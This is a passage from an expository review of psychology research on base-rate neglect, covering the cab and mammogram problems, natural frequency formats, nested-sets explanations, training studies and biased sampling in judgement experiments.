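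McNair and Feeney removed the difference by giving both groups the same false-alarm figure and telling only one group a cause of the false alarms. In their first experiment, 64 people in Belfast solved problems while holding other information in memory. Knowing the cause did not produce more correct answers, though some evidence suggested that it reduced neglect. In two further experiments without the memory task, knowing the cause produced more correct answers, but fewer than Krynski and Tenenbaum had found. McNair and Feeney suggest that populations may differ in how well they reason about statistics. *Causal explanation improves judgment under uncertainty, but rarely in a Bayesian way* (Hayes, Ngo and colleagues, 2018) reports no increase in correct answers in its first two experiments. A causal explanation may therefore help people avoid gross errors more reliably than it helps them find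 the right answer.

### Attention to one feature

Bordalo and colleagues offer a more general explanation for why wording matters so much. They propose that people simplify a problem by concentrating on some of its features, and use only the numbers that belong to those features. Their urn problem, with a prior of 25% for urn A and a ball whose colour is 80% accurate evidence, shows how this produces clusters of answers:

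- Someone who thinks only about how the urn was chosen compares 25% with 75% and answers 25%.
- Someone who thinks only about the colour of the ball compares 80% with 20% and answers 80%.
- Someone who thinks about both compares 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 with 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and gives the correct answer, 57%.
- Someone who thinks about neither answers 50%.

In the model, a feature draws more attention when the wording brings it readily to mind (prominence) and when it sharply separates the two hypotheses (contrast). The researchers define contrast as the difference between the two figures a person compares, divided by their sum. It is 0.5 for the choice of urn and 0.6 for the colour of the ball, but only 0.14 for the two together, so the correct approach, which combines both, stands out less than either partial one. The model also includes a random term, so different people can attend to different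 features of the same problem.

To test the role of contrast, the researchers kept the prior at 15% and raised the accuracy of the evidence from 70% to 90%. If people gave the prior and the evidence fixed weights, everyone's answer should have risen. Instead, some people switched clusters, so the share answering with the base rate fell from 33% to 23% and more people answered with the likelihood. To test prominence, the researchers described the urns in the language of the cab problem, saying that a marble matched the colour of its jar about 80% of the time. The ratio of 80% answers to 25% answers rose from 0.8 to 2.2. They also did the reverse in the cab problem. They called the witness "very unreliable", while leaving his accuracy at 80%, and stressed that a large majority of cabs in their version were Blue. More people then answered with the base rate.

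Participants' accounts of their reasoning were consistent with their answers. Those who said they considered only the choice of urn were about 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. People gave these accounts after answering, so some may have been justifying a number they had already chosen. The researchers also asked people to explain their reasoning in their own words before showing them a list of features, and these explanations helped predict the answers too.

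In another experiment, some people gave a wrong answer that neither neglect nor conservatism would predict. When the question asked only for the probability of urn A, without mentioning urn B, the share of people answering 20% rose from 7% to 19%. They had apparently multiplied 25% by 80% and stopped there. Their answer was lower than the prior, although the evidence favoured urn A.

An older study by Bar-Hillel also suggests that people often answer with a number given in the problem. She asked people to imagine ten urns, each with 75% of its beads in one colour, and a sample of three blue beads and one red drawn from one of them. The correct probability that this urn was mostly blue is 97% if eight of the ten urns are mostly blue, and 90% if five are. The most common answer was 75% in both cases. People who gave this answer neglected the base rate, but they did not judge on likelihoods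 alone, which would have given 90%.

The attention account explains the clusters better than any fixed pair of weights can. It is less able to predict which wording will attract attention in a new problem, because the researchers estimate prominence from people's answers and reports rather than derive it from a theory. Failing to notice the base rate is also different from judging it irrelevant. Half of Lyon and Slovic's participants rejected the base rate after reading an argument for using it, so drawing their attention to it was evidently not enough. The "very unreliable" wording could also have worked simply by making readers distrust the witness, since they might take the court's opinion of the witness as information.

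### Is 41% the right answer?

To get 41%, a person must accept that this cab had a 15% chance of being Blue before the witness spoke. But the 15% is Blue's share of the city's cabs, and the relevant group is cabs in hit-and-run accidents at night in that part of town. Blue might run more cabs at night, or hire worse drivers. Bar-Hillel agrees that a rate for the district where the accident happened could replace the citywide rate. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a reply to Koehler's review, Levi (1996) argues that Koehler paid too little attention to the difference between permitting people to use a base rate as their probability and requiring them to. On this view, people may use 15% as their prior for the cab but don't have to.

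Sometimes the base rates for the available groups don't determine an answer. Bar-Hillel told 117 people that 80% of the doctoral students in a school of social sciences were male and 70% of the students in its sociology department were female. She then asked them to judge whether a doctoral student in sociology was male. Nobody can calculate a unique answer without knowing how the two groups overlap, and she counted no answer as wrong.

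An answer of 80% in the cab problem is harder to defend this way. It requires a prior of 50%, so each Blue cab would have to be 5.7 times as likely as a Green one to have such an accident (85/15). If it were three times as likely, the answer would be 68%. Someone who doesn't know which company is more dangerous has no reason to adjust the fleet share in Blue's favour. The intercom problem also weakens this defence, because it has the same accident and fleet shares, and people who rejected those shares as the wrong reference class in the cab problem should have rejected them there too. Still, the objection does complicate the comparison with Tversky and Kahneman's causal version. A company's share of accidents is a better reference class than its share of cabs, so people may have had good reason to give it more weight, whether or not they were thinking about causes.

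People might also doubt the base rate itself. Welsh and Navarro (2007), in *Seeing is Believing*, defend this kind of doubt with the example of someone who has seen 999 white swans in Europe and then sees a black one on arriving in Australia. That person would be unwise to give the next Australian swan a 99.9% chance of being white. Welsh and Navarro argue that people should discount a base rate if the observations behind it are old, few, from another place or collected by someone else.

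In their experiment, 20 people imagined surveying an alien planet. In one scenario, their team had found that 50 of 200 predators (25%) were dangerous to humans, and they had now observed four more, of which three were dangerous. Pooling all the observations gives 53/204, or 26%. Some scenarios described the earlier sample as trustworthy (recent, local and the participant's own), and others as untrustworthy (old, distant and someone else's). The researchers analysed the answers of the 14 people who showed no sign of extrapolating a trend. In all 12 comparisons, the average estimate was closer to the pooled figure when the earlier sample was trustworthy. The researchers estimated that an observation from an untrustworthy sample counted about a quarter as much as a new one.

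Trust did not remove the bias, however. In 23 of the 24 conditions, the average estimate was still too close to the new sample, partly because people did not treat a sample of 200 as nearly ten times as informative as one of 20. The task also differed from the cab problem, because participants estimated a proportion rather than deciding between two explanations of one event.

Distrust of the fleet figures would justify answering 80% in the cab problem only if someone dismissed those figures entirely while fully accepting the court's figure for the witness. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the fleet figures are worthless, in which case the two colours are equally probable. The prior is then halfway between 15% and 50%, and the answer is 66%. Bar-Hillel's suicide problem provides further evidence against distrust as the explanation. In some versions, she left out the proportion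 of married people and asked participants to estimate it themselves. Their median estimate was 80%, yet the most common answer to the main question was still 75%, so they had neglected a base rate they supplied themselves.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected in 1983 to the assumption that the witness's hit rate stays the same when the base rate changes. His objection comes from signal-detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. At night, a cab might look anything from clearly Green to clearly Blue, and the witness has to decide how blue it must look before he says "Blue". If he knows that most cabs are Green, he should require it to look bluer.

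Suppose, for example, that the court showed the witness equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and that his impressions of each colour follow bell curves of the same width. With his cut-off halfway between the two curves, he identifies 80% of each colour correctly. If he kept that cut-off on the street, he would still identify 80% of cabs correctly, while someone who called every cab Green would be correct for 85%. To make as few mistakes as possible, he should say "Blue" only when his impression is at least 5.7 times (85/15) as typical of a Blue cab as of a Green one. With the same eyesight, his hit rate then falls from 80% to 43%, and his false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 3.1%. A report of "Blue" now has a likelihood ratio of about 14, and the probability that the cab was Blue is 71%.

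Bar-Hillel had treated the witness's hit rate as constant, and Birnbaum's objection shows that this is a substantial assumption about a human observer. The correct answer depends on which colours the court showed the witness and whether he adjusted his cut-off afterwards, and the problem does not include either fact. If he did not adjust it, 41% is still correct. A participant who answered 80% for Birnbaum's reason would also have to assume that the witness used the base rate carefully.

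Some readers may instead have thought the court found that 80% of the witness's statements were true, whichever colour he named. Bar-Hillel observes that a witness could achieve this only through a complex set of biases that changed with the base rate. With 15% Blue cabs, it is impossible, because if 80% of the cabs he called Blue and 20% of those he called Green were Blue, at least 20% of all the cabs would have to be Blue.

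People also neglected the base rate in the suicide problem. Birnbaum's objection does not apply there, because the evidence is a pair of population rates rather than a report from a witness who could adjust a cut-off.

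## The medical test problem and natural frequencies

Doctors interpret test results as part of their work, so medical problems can show whether training and experience protect people from base-rate neglect. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing else is known about that person.

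The question leaves out the hit rate. If the test detects every case, then among 1,000 people it will be positive for the one who is sick and for about 50 who are healthy, so the answer is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave this answer, while 27 said 95%. In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues put the same question to 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, and 14 answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer was again 95%, given by 27 people (Greenspun, 2015, *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*).

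It is hard to tell how people arrive at 95%. They may subtract the false-alarm rate from 100%, which gives the share of healthy people who test negative. They may take the 5% to mean that the test is right 95% of the time for everyone. Or they may compare the two likelihoods and ignore the base rate, which gives 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. Only this last method uses the likelihoods alone.

The mammogram problem, with its base rate of 1%, hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 9.6%, is more revealing because it states the hit rate. It comes from Eddy's *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982), which examined how physicians decide whether to perform a biopsy on a woman with a breast mass. The Association for Psychological Science recounts that about 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer at around 75%, almost ten times the correct figure. Pannell Discussions' *Reasoning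 with probabilities* (2011) describes a similar study in which only four of 24 doctors came close to the correct answer. By far the most common answer was 90%, the test's hit rate. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier research in which clinicians often made the same mistake and were correct only 10% of the time.

Clinicians can also misjudge the probability of disease before the test. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about four realistic cases, including a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or specific risk factors for breast cancer. All types of practitioner overestimated the probability of disease both before and after testing. A doctor who is too confident after a positive test may therefore have started from an inflated prior rather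 than neglected an accurate one.

### The mammogram problem in percentages and in counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, adapted Eddy's figures to a 40-year-old woman who has a positive mammogram at a routine screening. In percentages, Bayes' rule gives

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8%

The same information in counts is that 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. Altogether 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer:

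8 / (8 + 95) = 8 / 103 = 7.8%

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call the process that produces such counts natural sampling, and the counts have become known as natural frequencies. They imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people and remembers which had a certain disease and which had a certain symptom. To judge how likely the next patient with the symptom is to have the disease, she needs only the number of people who had both the symptom and the disease (a) and the number who had the symptom without the disease (b). The probability is a/(a + b).

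To see why this works, let N be the number of people she has seen, p the base rate of the disease, h the symptom's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. Then

a = N × p × h and b = N × (1 − p) × f

a / (a + b) = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

N cancels, leaving Bayes' rule. The doctor doesn't have to multiply by the base rate because her counts already reflect it. The rarer the disease, the fewer sick people she has met. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore describe neglect of base rates as "perfectly rational" in natural sampling. Natural frequencies make base-rate neglect harmless without removing it, so a correct answer in this format is not evidence that someone knows how much weight to give a prior.

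Counts lose this advantage if a researcher fixes the group sizes in advance. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 women with cancer and 1,000 without. The test is positive for 800 of the first group and 96 of the second, so 800 of the 896 women who test positive have cancer. That is 89%, the likelihood-only answer. Psychologists call such counts normalised frequencies. They don't show how common cancer is, so a reader has to multiply in the base rate, as with percentages.

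Natural frequencies also hold only for the population they came from, so someone who remembers only "8 of 103" cannot work out the probability for a different population. In a clinic where 5% of women have cancer, the same test would be positive for 40 of every 50 women with cancer and 91 of every 950 without it, so about 30% of the women who test positive would have cancer.

### What people do with the numbers

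Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the effect of counts by giving 15 problems, including the mammogram and cab problems, to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. The students wrote down their reasoning as they worked. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was correct to within rounding and the notes showed a valid method. When the problems gave percentages, 16% of answers met this standard, compared with 46% when they gave counts. The table shows the share of answers that came from each method across all 15 problems, and the answer each method gives for the mammogram problem.

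| Method | Mammogram answer | Share with percentages | Share with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 7.8% | 16% | 46% |
| Hit rate, or a figure within 5 points of it | about 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Base rate × hit rate | 0.8% | 9% | 4% |
| Hit rate − false-alarm rate | 70.4% | 7% | 1% |
| Base rate alone | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Other or unclear | – | 44% | 33% |

The table has no row for the likelihood-only answer, 89%. Hardly anyone seems to have given it, although some cases may be among the answers that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage could not classify. Students who left out the base rate mostly repeated the hit rate or adjusted it slightly. A smaller group used both likelihoods but subtracted one from the other. Eddy's physicians answered around 75%, which is between the answers these two methods give. Students who multiplied the base rate by the hit rate used the base rate but left out the healthy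 women who test positive.

Woike and colleagues found similar results in a much larger analysis of more than 10,000 answers, which Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) describe in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. The analysis compared the answers with six rules. Five were the methods in the table, and the sixth subtracts the false-alarm rate from 100%, which would give 90.4% for the mammogram problem. Together the rules accounted for about 64% of answers to problems in percentages. People whose answers matched Bayes' rule took longer and usually reported using all three numbers.

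Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's comparison changed the question as well as the numbers. The percentage version asked for the probability that one woman had cancer, while the version with counts asked how many women in a new sample would have it. Two further comparisons help separate the possible causes. When the problem stated only that 10.3% of women test positive and that 0.8% both test positive and have cancer, readers just had to divide, and 28% of answers were Bayesian. Simplifying the calculation therefore helped even without counts. Giving the same figures as counts, 103 and 8 in every 1,000, raised the share to 50%.

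In the other comparison, 15 students at the University of Konstanz solved problems about either the probability for a single person or the percentage of a group, as in "1% of women". They gave 66 Bayesian answers to the single-person problems and 60 to the group problems, out of about 540 each. Describing a group instead of an individual made little difference when the numbers were still percentages.

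### How much counts help

In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis of two decades of such experiments. Their earlier summary, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), covers 90 comparisons from 30 papers. On average, about 4% of people solve the problems when they are stated in percentages, and 24% when they are stated in natural frequencies. Fenwick and colleagues report that adding a diagram raises these figures to 26% and 47%. The benefit of natural frequencies is thus well established, but three quarters of people given them still fail without a diagram. Adding a diagram to a problem in percentages helps about as much as restating it in natural frequencies.

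Even the average of 24% depends on who takes part and how the problem is worded. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults, using medical problems from earlier research. In the first, 100 of every 10,000 people have a form of diabetes, and a genetic test is positive for 95 of those 100 and for 4,950 of the other 9,900. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 95 out of 5,045, or 1.9%. Only 3.4% of people solved the problem when it used percentages, and 1.0% solved it when it used counts and the original wording.

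The researchers then reworded the version with counts. They tied each number more closely to its group, removed the conditional sentences and introduced the false positives with the words "In addition to those 95 people". This time 11.2% solved it. In a problem about prenatal screening, similar changes raised the share who solved it from 1.5% to 27.6%. Adding a cause for the false positives, which had helped in some experiments with percentages, made no reliable difference.

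Sirota and colleagues also compared natural with normalised frequencies, using the improved wording for both. With natural frequencies, 22.7% of answers were correct, compared with 4.3% with normalised ones. As the algebra predicts, counts help when they include the base rate, and clear wording cannot make up for leaving it out.

### Why most people still fail

Arithmetic is not the main obstacle. When Sirota and colleagues presented one of their problems as a bare sum, so that people knew which numbers to combine, 86.7% of 849 people solved it. No more than 21.1% of any group solved the same problem in words.

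Some people given counts make the opposite mistake to base-rate neglect, ignoring the test result and answering with the base rate. In the diabetes problem with counts and the original wording, about 70 of the 198 participants did this, usually answering 100 out of 10,000. Because the base rate of 1% is close to the correct answer of 1.9%, the typical error was only about 1 percentage point, compared with 53 points in the percentage version. A researcher who looked only at the size of the errors would conclude that counts had greatly improved people's reasoning, even though hardly anyone had found the right answer.

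Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people turn the counts back into percentages, which is another reason they fail. The researchers gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem in each format and asked them to write down their calculations. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle pricks, as do 190 of the 99,990 people who are not addicted. Of the people with fresh needle pricks, 10/(10 + 190), or 5%, are addicted.

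When the problem came in counts, 49% of the students calculated with percentages anyway. Only 18% of those who received percentages switched to counts. The format in which students calculated mattered much more than the format they had received:

| Heroin problem | Calculated with counts | Calculated with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Received counts | 61% correct | 9% correct |
| Received percentages | 53% correct | 13% correct |

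Weber and colleagues attribute the switch to schooling. German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities, and people often keep to a method they have practised even when an easier one is available. Some students may also have thought that only probabilities count as proper mathematics.

The students chose how to calculate, so those who used counts may have succeeded because they were better at mathematics. This is less likely because students training to teach at academic secondary schools, who solved 50% of the problems against 21% for the others, were no more likely to use counts. The experiment may, however, overstate how common the switch is. Students were asked for a "proportion" so that they could use either format, whereas most problems in natural frequencies require an answer in the form "__ out of __". Even among students who received counts and used them, 39% got the heroin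 problem wrong.

### Minds adapted to counts, or visible subsets?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain the advantage of counts partly by evolution. Humans and other animals encountered events one at a time long before anyone invented percentages. If the mind evolved procedures for statistical inference, they argue, those procedures should work on counts. People could then fail with percentages and still have these procedures, just as a calculator that can multiply will produce nonsense when given Roman numerals. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed a stronger version of this explanation, in which some of the mind's reasoning mechanisms take frequencies as input and produce frequencies as output.

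The rival nested-sets explanation is that counts help because they show which groups contain which. The 8 women with cancer who test positive are among the 10 with cancer, who are among the 1,000 screened. Percentages obscure this because 80% and 9.6% are shares of different groups. If this explanation is correct, any format that reveals the subsets should help, even one without counts.

One way to decide between them is to keep the subsets but remove the groups of people. In 2001 Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez did this by describing an individual's chances. In such a problem, a woman might have 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and in 8 of those 10 she would also test positive. They found that chances could help as much as counts of people.

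Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their critics had confused natural frequencies with frequencies in general, and that their 1995 account already included subsets and simpler arithmetic. The reply is partly convincing, because chances of this kind have the same structure as natural frequencies and lead to the same calculation, 8/(8 + 95). Girotto and Gonzalez's result is therefore stronger evidence against a mechanism that needs countable individuals than against the claim that natural sampling simplifies the calculation.

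Fenwick and colleagues review two later sets of experiments that also support the nested-sets explanation. In one, students learned to solve the problems with diagrams, in lessons worded in terms of either chances or frequencies. Between 64% and 74% of answers were correct after training, and about 55% a week later. The results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. The other set tested the psychologist Gary Brase's proposal that pictures help most when they resemble real, countable individuals. More realistic icons did not improve performance, and pictures helped only when they clarified subsets that the text had left obscure.

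Differences between people are harder to interpret. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, reasoned that an evolved procedure should handle natural frequencies automatically, while working through subsets should take deliberate thought. They found that differences in how people think predict success. In an earlier experiment with 342 college students, Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu found that counts mainly helped people who were good with numbers (abstract on the blog Statistical Modeling, 2009). Brase accepts such findings but argues that able people are better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind, so both explanations can accommodate the same correlations.

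Other experiments suggest that neither counts nor visible subsets are enough. Ayal and Beyth-Marom, in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, varied how many steps a problem required and whether the question and data shared a format. Counts helped only when the problem required a single step and the formats matched. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people who could handle a pack of cards representing the problem reasoned better, even when the text gave probabilities for a single event. Neither showing all the subsets nor providing countable cards fully explained the improvement.

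Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, tested whether counts help with joint probabilities, such as the probability that a woman has cancer and also tests positive. If 2% of women have cancer and the test detects 80% of cases, this probability is 1.6%, or 160 out of 10,000. They asked 335 students for all four combinations of having or not having cancer and testing positive or negative. They also asked similar questions about a school economics course. The students received either a text or one of four diagrams.

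Counts had no general advantage over percentages. They helped in a double tree, a diagram that divides the women both by disease and by test result. In a two-by-two table, percentages did better, probably because the reader could copy a single figure instead of finding both 160 and 10,000. Percentages also did better in the text, which the researchers had not expected, since the students had to multiply 2% by 80%. This may be because the text paired 160 with the 200 women who had cancer, so students had to find the right total elsewhere.

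If people were generally better with counts, counts should have helped here too. The results suggest that a format helps when it brings the reader closer to the answer the question requires. This fits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's claim about simpler calculations but doesn't support their claim about evolution. Johnson and Tubau's review, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, finds general agreement that clear subsets help, whatever the reason.

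### Training and expertise

Teaching helps, as it should if people fail because they do not know which numbers to combine. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to insert percentages into Bayes' theorem and others to turn the percentages into grids or trees of counts. According to Fenwick and colleagues, almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards, the group that learned the formula got about 60% of answers correct, and the groups that learned to use counts got 75% to 90%. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to about 20%, while the others had kept their skill. But when the researchers offered a reward for good performance, people who had learned the formula stayed at about 70%, partly because some reviewed it in the meantime.

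Earlier education also matters. In a study of South Korean medical students, about 86% of answers were correct after training with either method. Students who were new to the subject gained more from counts, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. Diagrams can help too. When advanced medical students received completed diagrams, they solved 70% to 73% of problems in percentages, not far below the 80% they solved with counts. In *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*, Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2026) found that people learned more from drawing a two-by-two table, or a square divided into areas that represent the probabilities, than from the formula.

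Fenwick and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on which format helps beginners and should also study the minority who succeed with percentages. They compare Bayesian reasoning to chess or reading X-rays, skills in which people learn several methods and when to use each. The six rules that Woike and colleagues identified cannot show how skilled people reason, because someone can use all three numbers and get the right answer without following the textbook formula.

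Some participants in the 1995 experiments used such alternatives. One student drew a beam to represent everyone in the problem, cut it in two at the base rate, marked off the part of each piece that would have the symptom, and compared the two parts. Others used approximations. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that dividing the base rate by the false-alarm rate comes close to the correct answer when a disease is rare, the hit rate is high, and most positive results are false. For the mammogram problem, this gives 1/9.6, or about 10%, instead of 7.8%. Little is known about whether experts rely on methods like these. Fenwick and colleagues report that mathematically trained people can be highly accurate with percentages, but their study of such experts is still in preparation.

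## Learning base rates from samples and feedback

In the studies described so far, people mostly received base rates as numbers in a problem. In everyday life, they more often learn them from cases they come across, such as patients, football matches or job applicants. People track frequencies well, often without trying, so we might expect experience to correct base-rate neglect, and sometimes it does. But experience can mislead people when the cases they see are a skewed selection, and it works slowly when they already believe they have the answer.

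### Looking up cases by test result or by disease

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler and his colleagues studied skewed samples by letting people gather their own evidence. In Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues (1999), *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments*, participants searched a database of women's medical records. The records followed the figures of the mammogram problem (Fiedler and Plessner, 2004, *Die Stichprobenfalle*, "The Sampling Trap"). Participants looked up as many records as they liked, then judged the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

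One group searched by test result, asking for a woman with a positive or a negative mammogram and then finding out whether she had cancer. The other searched by disease, asking for a woman with or without cancer and then finding out her test result. Every participant saw individual cases, so nobody had to work with percentages.

The two kinds of search produce very different samples. The table shows what a person would typically find among 100 records when the base rate is 1%, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 9.6%.

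| | Search by test result | Search by disease |
|---|---|---|
| Records looked up | 50 positive, 50 negative | 50 with cancer, 50 without |
| Positive, with cancer | 4 | 40 |
| Positive, without cancer | 46 | 5 |
| Share of positives with cancer | 8% | 89% |

People who search by test result can read the probability of cancer given a positive test directly from the sample. If they search by disease instead, half the women in the sample have cancer rather than 1 in 100, so an equally careful reading gives an estimate that is too high by about 80 percentage points.

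People who searched by test result gave consistently accurate judgements, even if they had looked up only a few positive results. Most of those who searched by disease gave answers that were far too high. A typical participant in this group looked up every woman with cancer in the database and about as many without it. Fiedler and colleagues found that judgements generally followed the samples closely, although the samples were even more distorted than the judgements. They concluded that people read their samples well but do not understand how their search method limits what a sample can show. Two further experiments supported this conclusion. In one, people chose between the two ways of searching, and in the other they rated how suitable different ways of sampling were.

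*Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) sets out the general theory that people can't observe a probability directly and have to infer it from samples, which come from the world or from memory and are often biased. On this view, a judgement can be badly wrong even when the person remembers the sample and reasons from it correctly.

### What it would take to correct the sample

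Let s be the share of women with cancer among the records a person looks up, and p their share in the population. Then

odds of cancer among positives in the sample = s/(1 − s) × likelihood ratio

odds of cancer among positives in the population = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio

When s is one half, the first line reduces to the likelihood ratio, 0.80/0.096, or 8.3. Odds of 8.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 89%, the likelihood-only answer. A person can therefore reach a likelihood-only judgement just by counting, without thinking about likelihoods.

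To correct the figure, the person has to replace the odds of cancer in the sample, 1 to 1, with the odds in the population, 1 to 99. Dividing 8.3 by 99 gives odds of 0.084, or a probability of 7.8%. This division is the multiplication by the prior odds that Bayes' rule requires. The sampling explanation accounts for where people get a misleading figure, but people who don't correct it are still failing to use the base rate.

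The correction is also easy to get wrong. Fiedler and Plessner imagine someone who looks up all the women with cancer but only 5% of the others, which makes cancer 20 times too common relative to no cancer. The odds should therefore be divided by 20, but Fiedler and Plessner describe the remedy as dividing the share found in the sample by 20. Suppose the database contains 50 women with cancer and 1,000 without, and the person looks up 50 of each. Of the women in the sample who tested positive, 89% have cancer, and dividing that share by 20 gives about 4%. The correct answer is 29%, because the full database contains 40 true positives and 96 false ones.

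Accuracy after searching by test result is not evidence that people use base rates either, because the records of women with positive results already reflect how rare cancer is, as natural frequencies do. The same sample would give a misleading hit rate. It contains far too many positive results, so nearly all the women with cancer in it tested positive.

### Football coaches

Most people are unfamiliar with medical tests, but they might notice a skewed sample in a field they know. Fiedler and Plessner therefore recruited 40 team-sport coaches from around Heidelberg, with an average of six years' experience. Each coach imagined needing a new footballer and received a box of 100 cards about one candidate. Each card recorded whether the candidate had played in a particular game and whether his team had played well.

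The team had played well in only nine games, and the candidate had taken part in seven of them. He had also taken part in 19 of the 91 games in which the team played badly. The team therefore played well in 7 of the 26 games he took part in, or 27%. The coaches drew at least ten cards and estimated this percentage.

The colour of a card showed half the coaches whether the candidate had played, and showed the others whether the team had played well. They had to draw the card to learn the rest. After answering, all the coaches read a written request to consider that the box held different numbers of blue and green cards, and then answered again.

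| | Colour showed whether he played | Colour showed how the team played |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 27% | 27% |
| Average in the cards drawn | 26% | 73% |
| Average first estimate | 25% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the note | 24% | 35% |

Coaches in the second group drew far too many of the team's few good games. If a coach drew equal numbers of good and bad games, the team would typically have played well in 79% of the sampled games with this player. The second group also rated him 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.2 in the first group.

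The base rate was visible throughout, and coaches in the second group could see from the colours that good games were rare before they drew a card. The average estimate of 64% was somewhat lower than the 73% in the cards, so a few coaches may have partly allowed for the base rate, or they may just have been wary of high numbers.

The note removed most of the error, which suggests that the coaches could correct for a skewed sample once they thought about it. The evidence would be stronger if another group had answered twice without the note, because being asked again may itself have made people doubt a high estimate. A general tendency to lower the second estimate is an unlikely explanation, since the first group barely changed its answers. But Fiedler and Plessner acknowledge that similar prompts had worked less well in other studies, and they did not test whether the coaches would avoid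 the mistake in a new task. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a related failure, in which people kept giving more weight to arguments they had heard repeatedly, sometimes even after a warning.

### How much sampling explains

Looking up equal numbers of sick and healthy women is a reasonable way to find out whether the test works. In a random sample of 100 women, only one would be expected to have cancer, and we would learn very little from her result about whether the test works. A sample of 50 sick and 50 healthy women is much better for that purpose, but it also makes the relation between disease and test result look stronger than it is in the population. With the mammogram figures, the correlation is 0.23 in the population and 0.71 in the balanced sample.

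Kareev and Fiedler (2003), in *On the Accentuation of Contingencies*, reanalyse the earlier data and suggest that participants who seemed to be poor statisticians may have been "sensitive research designers", who chose samples that would make any real relation easy to detect. In *Nonproportional Sampling and the Amplification of Correlations*, people who could choose their own samples again strongly preferred roughly equal numbers from each category, whatever the proportions in the population. This inflated the correlation in the sample, and their estimates followed the inflated figure more closely than the true one. These samples were suited to detecting whether two things are related, but participants also used them to judge how strongly.

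Sometimes people have no better sample available. To estimate how likely drunk drivers are to have an accident, researchers usually have to start from accident records, because it is impractical to follow drunk and sober drivers until some of them crash. Fiedler and Plessner believe such samples are typical in everyday life. A radiologist probably remembers the cancers better than the healthy patients, and newspapers report disasters. Their view is plausible, but their experiments assigned people to one kind of search or the other, so the results do not show how often each occurs outside the laboratory.

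It is less clear how far the explanation extends to word problems, where people are told the base rate instead of sampling. Fiedler and colleagues argue that the percentages in such problems are skewed in the same way, because 80% refers to the few women with cancer and 9.6% to the many without it. The same facts can be stated as shares of all women: 0.8% have cancer and test positive, and 9.5% test positive without having cancer. In their first experiment, counts worked better than percentages only when the percentages referred to groups of unequal size. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's results support this only in part, because their students did better when the percentages referred to all women, but better still with the same figures as counts.

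People's answers to the word problems also fit the sampling explanation poorly. People repeat the hit rate far more often than they answer 89%, the figure they would get from a balanced sample. Sampling therefore explains judgements based on collected cases better than it explains the classic errors on word problems.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

People avoid a skewed sample if they see cases as they occur and learn the outcome of every one. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) created these conditions to test whether feedback eliminates base-rate neglect. They told 64 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara that 15 of 100 projects were successes and 85 were failures. A computer picked a project at random and ran a test on it that was right 80% of the time. The students stated the probability of success if the test was positive and if it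 was negative. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $25.

The figures are the same as in the cab problem, so the correct answers are 41% after a positive test and 4% after a negative one. In the first round, fewer than 5% of the students gave the correct answers, and about 8% ignored the test and answered 15% both times. Another 56% answered 80% and 20%, which the researchers call perfect base-rate neglect. As in the cab problem, these students may have compared the likelihoods or just repeated the test's accuracy.

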